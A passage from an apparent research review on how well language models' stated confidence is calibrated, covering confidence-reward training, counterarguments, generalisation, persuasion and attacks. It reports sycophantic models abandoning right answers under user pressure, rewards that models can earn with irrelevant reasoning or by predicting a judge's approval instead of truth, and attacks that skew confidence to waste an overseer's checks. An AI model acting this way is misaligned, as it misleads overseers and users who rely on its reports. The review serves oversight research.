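*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried to train a model to estimate, in one attempt at a question, how often it would be right in ten. Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The target confidence for each question ranged from 5% if it was never right to 95% if it was always right. Although "self-consistency" in the title suggests agreement among answers, the targets depended on how many were right, so this was also training against outcomes.

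The preregistered version failed. It used only the 1,107 questions on which the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. Almost all of these questions had high confidence targets, so the model learned to state high confidence every time. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%.

An unplanned second version used all 2,000 questions and raised AUROC to 0.774. AUROC was 0.501 when the targets were shuffled among the questions, so the improvement depended on pairing each question with its own target. The model's accuracy was still only 49.7%, and its confidence was either 5% or 95% almost every time. It was right on 22% of the answers marked 5% and 77% of those marked 95%. An overseer who checked every answer marked 5%, about half the total, would catch roughly 77% of the errors. This version discriminated usefully but was poorly calibrated,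 the opposite of Reporter B. Both versions support Wang and colleagues' point that a model needs practice in giving low confidence.

Other researchers have trained models to question themselves directly. Jhaveri and colleagues did so for tasks in which the model tests guesses about hidden rules. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) did so for social bias, using five techniques that psychologists developed to reduce prejudice. In one technique, which resembles considering the opposite, the model notices a stereotype, imagines a person who defies it and fills in details about that person.

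Training on examples of these techniques reduced bias only modestly. Having the model apply a technique to its own first response worked much better, and on two of the three models it ranked best without any training. This suggests that an explicit step when answering can help more than a trained habit. But the training rewarded imitation rather than outcomes, and the tests measured stereotyping, so the results may have little bearing on confidence.

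### What counterarguments add to the reward

The cleanest test would be to train two models with the same confidence reward, only one of which writes counterarguments before stating its confidence, and compare their calibration and discrimination. No published study seems to have done this, so the separate effect of counterarguments is unmeasured, although there are several partial comparisons.

When Damani and colleagues removed the analysis step after training, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its Brier score from 0.21 to 0.23. Adding the same step to the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward reduced ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward therefore affected calibration far more than the analysis step did. But the RLCR model had always written an analysis during training, so some of its decline may come from the unfamiliar format. A model trained without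 the step might have learned to do without it.

They also tried two prompts when training on mathematics. One asked for an analysis of confidence, and the other added the detailed instructions to look for possible mistakes. They report no additional benefit from the longer prompt, but give no figures.

Better analyses may help more than longer instructions. The mathematics model's analyses were often generic, so the researchers first trained another copy on 500 solutions, each with a step-by-step check written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. After the same reinforcement learning, this copy had an AUROC of 0.78 and an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.67 and 0.10 without the extra training. This is the most encouraging result for counterarguments, because the examples contained no confidence numbers. But no control model was trained on 500 generic analyses, and the extra training could have helped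 in other ways.

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test, though it measured accuracy instead of stated confidence. The model answers a question, then writes the strongest case it can against that answer without knowing the correct one. It then judges whether the opposing case reaches the correct answer and gives a final answer. Training rewards the first answer, the judgment and the final answer. It also penalises the model for abandoning a correct answer or rejecting a correct challenge.

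Training with an opposing case raised the final accuracy of Qwen3 8B from 50.0% to 55.9% across nine sets of questions. Training the model to judge its own answer without an opposing case raised it to 52.4%. When the opposing case was unrelated to the answer, the gain was 2.7 points instead of 5.9. This suggests that the content of the counterarguments matters, although that version also lacked the part of the reward that depended on the content, which may explain some of the difference. The tests also gave every model a case against its first answer, which favours models trained on such cases.

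### Reasons that may not matter

The RLCR reward depends only on the answer and the stated confidence, so a model can earn all of it with an analysis that has no bearing on either. In one example, the trained model counted the films that five friends had watched and got 71 instead of 63, because it didn't subtract some they had seen together. Its analysis flagged an ambiguous phrase in the question but missed this mistake. Its stated confidence of 0.6 was sensibly cautious, but for the wrong reason. An overseer who relied on the analysis would have checked the wording of the question instead of the arithmetic.

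The separate classifier also shows that good confidence estimates don't require written reasons. It only read the solution and produced a number, yet it was nearly as good as RLCR on HotpotQA and discriminated better on mathematics. When Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model write several analyses of the same answer, its confidence usually changed little. The analyses may have contained the same doubts each time, or the confidence estimate may not have depended much on their content.

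Defenders can reply that training will favour reasons that help the model choose a better confidence score, even if the reward doesn't score those reasons directly. Damani and colleagues found some support for this by training classifiers to predict from the models' written output whether their answers were right. Small classifiers did better with the RLCR model's output, which included its analysis, than with the other model's. The largest did about equally well with either. The analyses therefore seem to make useful information easier to extract, but this doesn't show that the model itself uses it.

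### Questions without an answer key

The most serious limitation is that this training requires questions with known answers. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers, because checking other answers automatically was too unreliable. Abbasloo and Cheng likewise say that their evidence covers only answers that a program can check. Overseers need the most help with questions that are hard to check, such as whether a research plan will work, and asking for counterarguments at least doesn't require knowing the answers in advance.

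If human judgement replaces the answer key, the derivation implies that the best confidence to state is the probability that the judge will approve the answer, rather than the probability that it is correct. If the judge wrongly rejects one right answer in ten, a model that is certain of its answer should state 0.9. If the judge accepts 80% of persuasive wrong answers, a model that knows it is giving one should state 0.8. That confidence would accurately predict the judge's approval but dangerously mislead anyone who took it as the chance that the answer is correct. Tan and colleagues mention a milder form of this problem, in which grading errors affect the confidence that a model learns.

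Forecasts are a partial exception, because their outcomes eventually become known. For most other hard questions, developers would have to train models on questions they can check and hope that the calibration carries over.

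## Does the calibration survive a change of questions?

If arguing against an answer only makes people or models report lower confidence, whether or not the answer is right, the improvement in calibration should shrink or turn into underconfidence when the questions get easier. But if counterarguments help tell right answers from wrong ones, much of the improvement should persist, because confidence will fall mainly when the answer is wrong.

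### What a fixed cut does

Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.9 on questions it gets right 70% of the time, and learns to say 0.7 instead. It is now perfectly calibrated on those questions. If all it learned was to subtract 0.2, the same cut gives these results elsewhere:

| Questions | Share right | Confidence before → after | Overconfidence before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 0.70 | 0.90 → 0.70 | 0.20 → 0 |
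| Easier | 0.95 | 0.95 → 0.75 | 0 → −0.20 |
| Harder | 0.40 | 0.85 → 0.65 | 0.45 → 0.25 |

On the easier questions, where the model was perfectly calibrated, the cut makes it underconfident by 0.20. On the harder ones, the cut reduces its overconfidence from 0.45 to 0.25. In general, subtracting c from confidence that is too high by g changes the size of the error from g to |g − c|, which is an improvement only if g is more than half of c. Here, the cut helps only where the model was overconfident by more than 0.10. A developer who tried it only on hard questions would see calibration improve every time and could easily conclude that the method generalises.

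What the cut can't change is how much confidence responds to difficulty. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, measured this with a sensitivity ratio:

$$S=\frac{\text{mean confidence on easy questions}-\text{mean confidence on hard questions}}{\text{share right on easy questions}-\text{share right on hard questions}}$$

The ideal is 1, and someone who states the same confidence whatever the difficulty gets 0. In the example, the share of right answers differs by 0.55 between the easier and harder questions, but confidence differs by only 0.10. The ratio is therefore 0.18, both before and after the cut. A method that does more than lower confidence should raise the ratio. (It compares whole sets of questions, so researchers still need AUROC to see whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones within a set.)

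### People trained by feedback

The closest human precedent is the training that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) reported in *Training for calibration*, which used feedback rather than counterarguments. After each session, people received a graph of their calibration and several scores, which a researcher discussed with them for 5 to 10 minutes. According to Koriat and colleagues, calibration error fell from 0.015 to 0.005 and overconfidence from 0.063 to 0.020 over the 11 sessions.

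Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported that the improvement from their training generalised modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A shorter, three-session version of the training had the same pattern. Later papers describe this result differently. Koriat and colleagues wrote that the improvement did not generalise to tasks with different content, while Fischhoff and colleagues found some reassurance in its "modest generalization", which is closer to the original report.

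They also retested 15 of the trained people between three months and a year later, together with 12 untrained people and the eight experts on confidence judgements discussed earlier. The 500 questions asked which of two places had more people, which of two cities was farther from a third, or which of two events happened first. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff measured difficulty by the ratio of the two numbers involved, since two cities are easier to compare if one is three times as large. This let them label questions as easy or hard in advance. Labelling them by how many people got them wrong would have exaggerated the effect of difficulty on overconfidence.

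People got about 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how hard a test would have to be for each group to be neither overconfident nor underconfident.

| Group | Overconfidence | Calibration error | Sensitivity ratio | Share right at which overconfidence is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.057 | 0.0118 | 0.37 | 78% |
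| Trained | −0.029 | 0.0055 | 0.30 | 63% |
| Experts | −0.068 | 0.0100 | 0.60 | 58% |

When tested later, the trained people had less than half the calibration error of the untrained ones, but they were no more sensitive to difficulty. The training had apparently just moved the point at which they were well calibrated from fairly easy tests to harder ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggested that the trained group might have done better only because the test happened to be about as hard as the one they had trained on.

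If each group's trend continued in a straight line, the trained group would be overconfident by about 6 points on a test where people get 55% right, and the untrained group by about 14. On a test where people get 90% right, the trained group would be underconfident by about 19 points and the untrained group by about 8. The difference between the groups is very close to what lowering confidence by a fixed amount would produce, though the groups were small and consisted of different people.

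The experts were significantly more sensitive to difficulty than either of the other groups, so the original figures contradict the Perceptronics report's claim that the experts were no better than untrained people. Even the least sensitive expert had a ratio of 0.45. We can't tell whether studying overconfidence made them more sensitive, because nobody had tested them beforehand. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, who were among the experts, thought that full sensitivity might require noticing how sure one feels and then lowering that confidence if the question seems hard. They scored above average without consciously doing this, and didn't know how they had managed it.

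The 1980 study of counterarguments can't show whether writing them works any better than feedback across levels of difficulty. Koriat and colleagues used question sets of nearly equal difficulty, on which people in an earlier experiment had got between 64.2% and 64.9% of the answers right. This suited a comparison of instructions, but it meant that nobody listed reasons for an easy set. Listing reasons doesn't seem to have lowered confidence uniformly. People who listed every reason they could think of gave a probability of 0.5 more often and 1.0 less often, while their use of the numbers in between hardly changed. The remaining overconfidence was mostly in answers given a probability of 0.9 or above.

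In the two-choice experiment by Walters and colleagues, writing reasons for the other answer had no significant effect, either on topics where people were overconfident or on topics where they weren't.

### Learning about the subject

Feedback seems to have so little effect on sensitivity because people learn about their confidence ratings from it but nothing about the questions. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) compared the two kinds of information using questions on art history. Showing people how accurate their confidence had been reduced overconfidence without improving discrimination. People who were taught about art history improved at discrimination but became more overconfident.

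Earlier studies found much the same. Stone and Opel describe one by Benson and Önkal, in which people forecast football games. Feedback on calibration improved their calibration but not their discrimination, and feedback on discrimination improved neither. In an earlier experiment, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had some people study samples of European and American handwriting. Those people discriminated better and classified 71% of new samples correctly, compared with 51% for people who hadn't studied any.

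Counterarguments fall somewhere between these two kinds of information. They concern the particular question, so they could improve discrimination, but they add no knowledge that the answerer didn't already have. Their effect therefore probably varies with the subject. Someone who knows a subject well may recall a fact that counts against their answer. On an unfamiliar subject there is little to recall, and the request for counterarguments may only hint at lower confidence. If so, a method that discriminates well on familiar questions could lower confidence by the same amount on all unfamiliar ones, where an overseer is more likely to need discrimination.

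General training in calibration may still carry over a little to other kinds of questions. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, researchers had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the app's training, which took less than half an hour and wasn't about football, modestly reduced overconfidence and improved the students' Brier scores. The researchers compared students who were similar in other respects and urged caution because the effect was small.

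### Models on easy and hard questions

Models adjust their confidence too little for difficulty, as people do. The clearest evidence comes from LifeEval, a test that Michael and colleagues developed for their preregistered study of 11 models. The researchers give the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at which the person will die, then states how likely its guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the true probability from US life tables, so they could vary the difficulty without changing the type of question.

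In LifeEval, the models' mean confidence rose from 34.2% when the guess had to be within a year to 80.5% when it had to be within 20 years, while their true chance of success rose from 9.6% to 92.0%. The sensitivity ratio is about 0.56, close to that of the human experts, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. Difficulty is also unusually easy to see in LifeEval, because the question includes the margin of error.

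Subtracting 20 points from every answer would reduce overconfidence on the hardest questions from about 25 points to 5, but increase underconfidence on the easiest from about 12 points to 32. On ordinary tests, the models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. On science questions and a reading test, all but the smallest model were underconfident, so a method that always lowers confidence would have made their calibration worse.

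Some statistical explanations for this pattern in people don't apply here, because life tables fix the difficulty in advance and scoring each guess by its true probability removes luck. The limits of the probability scale could still contribute, since random error around a true chance of 9.6% can push a guess further up than down, but an overseer faces the same problem whatever the cause.

Models vary widely around the average. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rose with difficulty, using a coefficient that is about 0 if confidence falls in step with the chance of success and about 1 if confidence doesn't fall at all. The table shows this coefficient with the other main results.

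| Models | Mean confidence | Mean true chance of success | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.17 |
| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.73 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (a chat model) | 79.8% | 53.0% | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a reasoning model) | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.05 |

Cutting confidence by about 14 points would correct the chat models' average overconfidence but not their insensitivity. The reasoning models had almost no average overconfidence, so even a small cut across the board would make their calibration worse. These models are more than a year old, but the lesson also applies to newer models that are close to calibrated on some tasks.

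Michael and colleagues suggest that reflection and self-criticism may explain why the reasoning models did better, and that prompting or training models to do more of both could help further. They did not test this. None of the models had to write counterarguments, and reasoning models differ from chat models in many other ways.

### Methods tested on new questions

In the 2022 paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question, without having them write counterarguments. The predictions partly carried over to new kinds of tasks, but were less well calibrated there.

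Damani and colleagues found that training with RLCR, the confidence reward described in the last section, also improved calibration on kinds of questions not used in training, compared with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. The model analyses its own uncertainty in this method, which is something like generating a counterargument, but the comparison shows the effect of the whole method, not of that step alone. But when Wang and colleagues moved an RLCR-trained model from easier to harder mathematics, its confidence fell only about a quarter as much as its accuracy. If both falls are in percentage points, that is a sensitivity ratio of about 0.25, lower than the untrained people's 0.37.

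Among the prompting methods that ask for rival answers, asking for four guesses worked much like lowering confidence on every question. It helped on science questions, where models were very overconfident, but made GPT-4's calibration worse on trivia questions, where it was already good. DINCO held up better on both easier and harder questions, probably because its correction varies with the number of plausible rival answers to each question. The models didn't write reasons against their answers in either method.

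Prompts closer to counterarguments had little effect on forecasts of real events and lowered coding agents' estimates about equally for good and bad fixes. Jhaveri and colleagues found that a trained habit of testing guesses carried over to a different puzzle, but they did not measure confidence.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could use questions of medium difficulty to choose a counterargument prompt and find the fixed cut that lowers mean confidence by the same amount. They would then apply both, without further adjustment, to easier questions, harder questions and new subjects. If the counterarguments do more than lower confidence overall, they should achieve a higher AUROC than the cut, raise the sensitivity ratio and leave confidence nearly unchanged on easy questions. Published tests of this kind are hard to find.

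### The same question in a different context

A model may also check its answers less when only the text around the question changes. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models olympiad mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions. Each problem appeared alone, after a long extract from Shakespeare, together with a second problem, or after an unrelated problem in the same conversation.

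The models usually reasoned much less when other material was present. In the most extreme case, Gemini 3 Flash used 74% fewer tokens on science questions that followed an unrelated problem, though its accuracy barely changed (88.7% against 89.6%). Other models lost more accuracy. With Shakespeare before the science questions, gpt-oss-120b used 66% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%.

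Much of the lost reasoning was self-checking. Rodionov and colleagues found the point where Qwen3 32B first stated a possible answer in its solutions to a set of mathematics problems. With the Shakespeare extract, the reasoning before that point was 12% shorter and the reasoning after it was 36% shorter. The model didn't seem confused by the extract. It mentioned the extract briefly, if at all, and dismissed it as irrelevant.

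The checks might be shorter only because the model had reasoned differently up to that point. To rule this out, the researchers took reasoning that was nearly finished, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model rewrite them with different amounts of irrelevant text before the problem. The table shows how often the new ending stopped the reasoning or contained words typical of checking and doubt.

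| Irrelevant text | Reasoning stops | "Wait" | "Alternatively" | "But" | "Maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 17% | 46% | 23% |
| 128 tokens | 26% | 10% | 11% | 38% | 17% |
| About 16,000 tokens | 46% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 9% |

The preceding reasoning was identical, so the irrelevant text must have made the model more likely to stop. Stopping early could hurt calibration, because Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models became worse calibrated when researchers removed the parts of their reasoning that explored alternatives. A model that looks well calibrated on isolated test questions could therefore be less well calibrated at the end of a long session, even on equally difficult questions.

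Explicitly asking for counterarguments might bring back some of the checking. Rodionov and colleagues did not test this, but their results give reason to doubt it. Prompting and further training did little to make the models more robust to irrelevant text, and when the researchers forced extra self-checks, how well these worked still depended on whether the irrelevant text was there.

### How far trained habits carry over

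Developers who want a model to question itself everywhere would have to train the habit on a limited range of examples. Research on other trained behaviour gives some idea of how far the habit might spread. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several ways to reduce misbehaviour by older Claude models in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases similar to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas, a quite different task, reduced its misbehaviour on the test to almost nothing.

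Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, is less optimistic about such training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Both sources are about conduct rather than stated confidence, so they apply to calibration only by analogy. The analogy suggests that training a model on why some answers deserve doubt could generalize better to new questions than training it to give particular numbers on particular questions. It also suggests that developers should test the trained model on questions unlike those used in training, including easy ones that it usually gets right.

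## Does the calibration survive pressure from others?

Users often object to a model's answers, and sometimes the user is wrong. A model can fail in two ways. It can abandon a right answer, or lose confidence in it, because of a bad objection, or it can keep a wrong answer despite a good objection. Training a model to take counterarguments seriously should reduce the second failure but might increase the first, because the model may also give weight to bad objections.

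Pressure from a user can distort a model's confidence without changing its answer. If the model's confidence in a right answer drops from 0.9 to 0.5 because a user sounded annoyed, an overseer who checks every answer with confidence below 0.8 will check it unnecessarily.

### Training models to accept or resist persuasion

The best evidence on this worry comes from *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024). Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal had two small models argue about trivia questions, then used the arguments to train three versions each of several models. One version learned only to accept good corrections, another only to resist bad ones, and a third learned from equal numbers of both.

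The models were tested on new conversations. In half of these, the model's side had the right answer and the other speaker argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the model's side had a wrong answer and the other speaker argued for the right one. A model that never changed its answer would score 100% on the first half and 0% on the second, and one that always gave in would score 0% and 100%. Both would average 50%, so to score higher, a model has to tell good objections from bad ones.

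| Model | Training | Right after a bad objection | Right after a good objection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Accept only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
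| Llama 3.1 70B | Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training the larger model only to accept corrections made it worse at keeping right answers, though the results varied a lot between training runs. The result was clearer in a second test, where someone argued for misinformation over several rounds. The untrained 70B model adopted the misinformation 61% of the time, and the version trained only to accept corrections adopted it 86% of the time. So the worry is justified for models that learn to accept what others say. A model that learns to argue against its own answers might get better at judging arguments, but this experiment didn't test that.

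Balanced training avoided the problem and also helped when the objection contained no argument. After a user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained 70B model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the balanced version's stayed at about 73%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then looked at how the balanced 8B model decided whether to switch answers. They could predict its choice 96% of the time from the probabilities it gave to its current answer and the proposed one. How confident the speakers sounded made no significant difference. Weighing the two answers this way is sensible and resembles DINCO's comparison of rival answers. But if the model assigns a misconception a higher probability than the truth, it will probably still reject a good objection. The study also measured only answers, so we don't know how the training affected stated confidence.

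### Too attached and too easily swayed

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured how confidence responds to contradiction. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told it that another model had chosen the same latitude or the other one, or they didn't reveal that model's choice. The other model was invented, and they described it as right between 50% and 100% of the time. Gemma could see its own first answer in some cases but not in others. They estimated its confidence from token probabilities, rescaled to be well calibrated.

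Bayes' rule gives the right response to such advice. If Gemma has confidence p in its answer, and an adviser with accuracy a picks the other one, then

$$\text{new odds}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-a}{a}$$

These odds favour the original answer whenever p is greater than a. Gemma should therefore switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. With its first answer hidden, it switched far more readily:

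| Adviser's accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser who is right half the time on two-choice questions provides no information, yet Gemma usually dropped its own answer when such an adviser disagreed, unless it was more than 77% sure. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, compared with 1.1 times for supporting advice. The model therefore overreacted mainly to disagreement.

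Seeing its own answer had the opposite effect: it raised Gemma's confidence. With no useful advice, Gemma's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when its answer was hidden and about 21 points too high when the answer was visible. With contrary advice, its confidence was 30 points too low when the answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible. The overconfidence from seeing its own answer and the overreaction to contrary advice partly cancelled out. An evaluator who corrects only the overconfidence, for instance by presenting the model's answer as someone else's, could therefore make the model much too easy to sway.

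GPT-4o showed both errors too. However, the advice included only a verdict and a track record, so Kumaran and colleagues measured how models respond to contradiction rather than to counterarguments. Stated confidence might also behave differently from token probabilities.

Models can also become very confident in a false claim they have just accepted. *PARROT* (2025) reports that GPT-4 went along with false claims 80% of the time. Its confidence in the false answer rose by 0.69, while its confidence in answers it had originally got right fell by 0.51. Newer models seem to resist better, but not completely. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), GPT-5.2, acting as a tutor, gave way to appeals to authority or feelings in roughly 16% to 19% of cases, however confident the students sounded.

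### Debates with one winner

In a debate, a model hears objections to its case and has to judge how well it is doing. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, held 60 debates among ten models on six policy questions. Each side gave three speeches and privately estimated its chance of winning after each one.

Only one side can win, so the two sides' chances must add up to 100%. Two well-calibrated debaters might occasionally both give themselves a 60% chance, because neither has read the other's latest speech. But half of all debaters win, so their average confidence should be 50% in every round, no matter how good the speeches are or whom the judges choose. This test doesn't need reliable judges, which is useful because the AI judges in this study often disagreed with each other.

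The researchers repeated the debates with each model facing a copy of itself. They told each model that its opponent was equally capable. In one version, they also told it that its chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another, each side could see the other's stated confidence.

| Opponent | After first speech | After second | After third | Final total for both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 167% |
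| A copy of itself | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 150% |
| A copy, with confidence visible to both | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 148% |
| A copy, with the chance given as 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 114% |

The models were overconfident from the start and became more so as they read more objections. In 62% of the debates between different models, both sides finished at least 75% sure of winning. A model debating a copy of itself has no reason to expect an advantage, but confidence still rose by 11 points in those debates. It rose by 7 points even among models that had been told their chance of winning was 50%.

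Some of the rise in confidence may come from when the researchers asked about it. The models always stated their confidence just after writing their own speech and before reading the reply. If models trust their own text more, this timing would raise the numbers, and asking just after the opponent's speech might produce lower ones. The models also had to defend whichever side they were given, so the results may not apply to a model that is free to change its answer. People also overrate their chances of winning in this situation. Prasad and Nguyen cite an earlier study in which college debaters put theirs at 65% on average.

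They also tried a prompt very close to asking for counterarguments, which told models to think through why they would win but also why their opponent could win. Confidence then rose by only 3 points over the debate, from 67.0% to 70.1%, instead of the usual 10 or 11. Encouragingly, this suggests that counterarguments can stop a model from becoming surer simply by arguing. But the models still finished 20 points overconfident, and part of the effect may come from the hint that the opponent could win. When the researchers told models that their opponent was highly skilled, without asking for any reasons, the rise shrank to 6.7 points.

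### When agreement raises confidence

Confidence should sometimes rise after a discussion. In *CRAwDAD*, where Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 debated yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, confidence rose both when one model persuaded the other and when they agreed. When the second model agreed straight away, it was usually very confident, even if the first had not been.

Part of this rise was justified, because debate increased Qwen3's accuracy from 84.2% to 89.4% and DeepSeek-R1's from 78.0% to 87.5%. It corrected many more answers than it made wrong. Agreement between two models is also evidence that an answer is right. Before debate, Qwen3 answered 71.5% of the hardest questions correctly and DeepSeek-R1 answered 67.9% correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 49% of these questions and both wrong on 9%, so they would agree on 58%. Of the answers they agreed on,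 84% would be right.

In fact, the two models agreed immediately on about three quarters of the hardest questions, probably because some questions misled both models and because the second model had read the first one's answer before giving its own. Either cause would make their agreement weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. Even after debating, each model got about a fifth of these questions wrong, so near-certainty was not justified.

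Two other findings suggest that the models judged the evidence poorly. First, their initial confidence was about as high on wrong answers as on right ones, although the prompt told the first speaker to be self-confident, which could account for some of the high confidence. Second, they were more likely to give way to a more confident opponent. They might have been responding to the opponent's stated confidence, but the more confident arguments might also have been better. An overseer who uses a second model as a check should therefore get its answer before showing it the first model's. Otherwise, agreement between the two will be weaker evidence that the answer is right.

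### Asking for confidence during persuasion

Psychologists have found that people can become harder to persuade after reflecting on how sure they are. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested whether the same is true of models. Six models answered yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and hateful posts. GPT-4o then gave them up to four rounds of arguments for the wrong answer. The paper defined a model's robustness as 100% minus the share of questions on which it switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

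In a second version, the models also stated their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer. This reduced average robustness in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. Qwen2.5 72B became less robust to every persuasion strategy on every set, by 6 to 25 points. Qwen2.5 7B's robustness fell from 61% to 5% on hateful posts in the simplest version of the test.

Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B mostly became more robust, with Mistral gaining 36 points on general knowledge. But these two were initially the easiest to persuade, with average robustness of 3.5% and 19.7%, so their robustness had the least room to fall.

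It isn't clear why asking for confidence had this effect. It may have brought out doubts the models would otherwise not have expressed, or the extra task may have interfered with the original one. A control that asked for an unrelated number would help distinguish these explanations. Because every argument supported a false answer, the lower robustness could reflect either gullibility or a general openness to objections, which would be useful when an objection is right.

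The confidence scores were still informative. They started at about 4.2 out of 5 and fell gradually before a model yielded to pressure, so an overseer could use a falling score as a warning. Asking for the score in a separate copy of the conversation would be safer, because stating it there can't affect the model's next response.

Huang and colleagues also trained each model on 400 examples of resisting persuasion. On questions where the models had previously given way in at least one condition, robustness rose from 60.1% to 98.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 35.7% to 79.3% for Mistral, but only from 13.1% to 13.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. Simply instructing a model to keep correct answers when faced with persuasive arguments raised GPT-4o-mini to 95.0% and Llama 3.3 70B to 39.2%. However, a model that ignored every objection would score 100% on this test. Such a model can do badly when the objection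 is right, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' resist-only models did.

### Deliberate attacks

Someone might also tamper with a model's input to change its stated confidence. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested attacks designed to lower it. Average confidence fell by almost 30 points in the worst case, but most attacks lowered it much less. Two of those aimed at the user's question lowered the average by 6 and 8 points, and GPT-4o's average fell by 5 to 7 points. Most of the drop came from a minority of answers, whose confidence fell by about 18 points. The attacks also changed many answers, including up to 100% of the originally correct ones in some tests.

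An 18-point drop would lower confidence in a right answer from 0.9 to below a threshold of 0.8. An attacker could use this to spend an overseer's 40 checks on right answers, leaving none for the wrong ones. Raising confidence in wrong answers would be more dangerous, but Obadinma and Zhu did not test this. They expected it to have less effect because models already state high confidence.

The attacks reduced confidence most where it was lower to start with. When the model was asked to rate each step of its reasoning as well as its final answer, its confidence was much lower and also fell more under attack. If counterarguments lower a model's confidence, they could make it easier for attacks to lower it further. This is only a possibility, because none of the prompts asked for counterarguments.

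None of the defences worked reliably. Two altered the input before it reached the model, but they left most of the attack's effect in place and also changed average confidence on ordinary questions, in one case by about 25 points. Filters meant to detect the attacks usually missed them.

But steady confidence isn't always a good sign. When Obadinma and Zhu removed words from the questions, the answers changed more and more, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its starting level, even with most of the question gone. Confidence that hardly changes with the question will also hardly change under attack. Yet harmless changes in wording do affect stated confidence. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), it was less stable when researchers reworded the request for confidence than when they reworded the request for an answer.

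### Tests still missing

These studies don't show how a model trained to write counterarguments to its own answers responds to pressure from others. Abbasloo and Cheng's training, which penalises both kinds of failure, is promising, but they tested it only with challenges the model had written itself. Objections from an insistent user, or from a stronger model arguing for something false, could affect it differently.

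A proper test would again need two models trained with the same confidence reward, one with counterarguments and one without. Both would answer the same questions and then receive several kinds of reply:

| First answer | Reply | What a well-calibrated model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Unsound objection | Lose little or no confidence |
| Wrong | Sound objection | Lose a lot of confidence or switch |
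| Right or wrong | Disagreement without reasons | Adjust according to the speaker's track record |
| Right or wrong | Neutral request for more detail | Keep the same average confidence |

Two recent papers offer useful parts of this design. The training examples in *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) vary social pressure and evidence separately. In some, a self-described Nobel laureate insists on one view while the supplied text supports the other, so a model has to follow the evidence over the speaker. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses neutral follow-up questions to separate deference to the user from changes in confidence caused by the model's own earlier answers.

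Researchers would also need to measure AUROC before and after each kind of reply, to tell whether a model has become better at judging objections or just more ready to doubt in general. The objections should include kinds the model didn't see in training, since it could learn to dismiss familiar bad arguments and still accept new ones.

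## Does the stated number report what the model holds?

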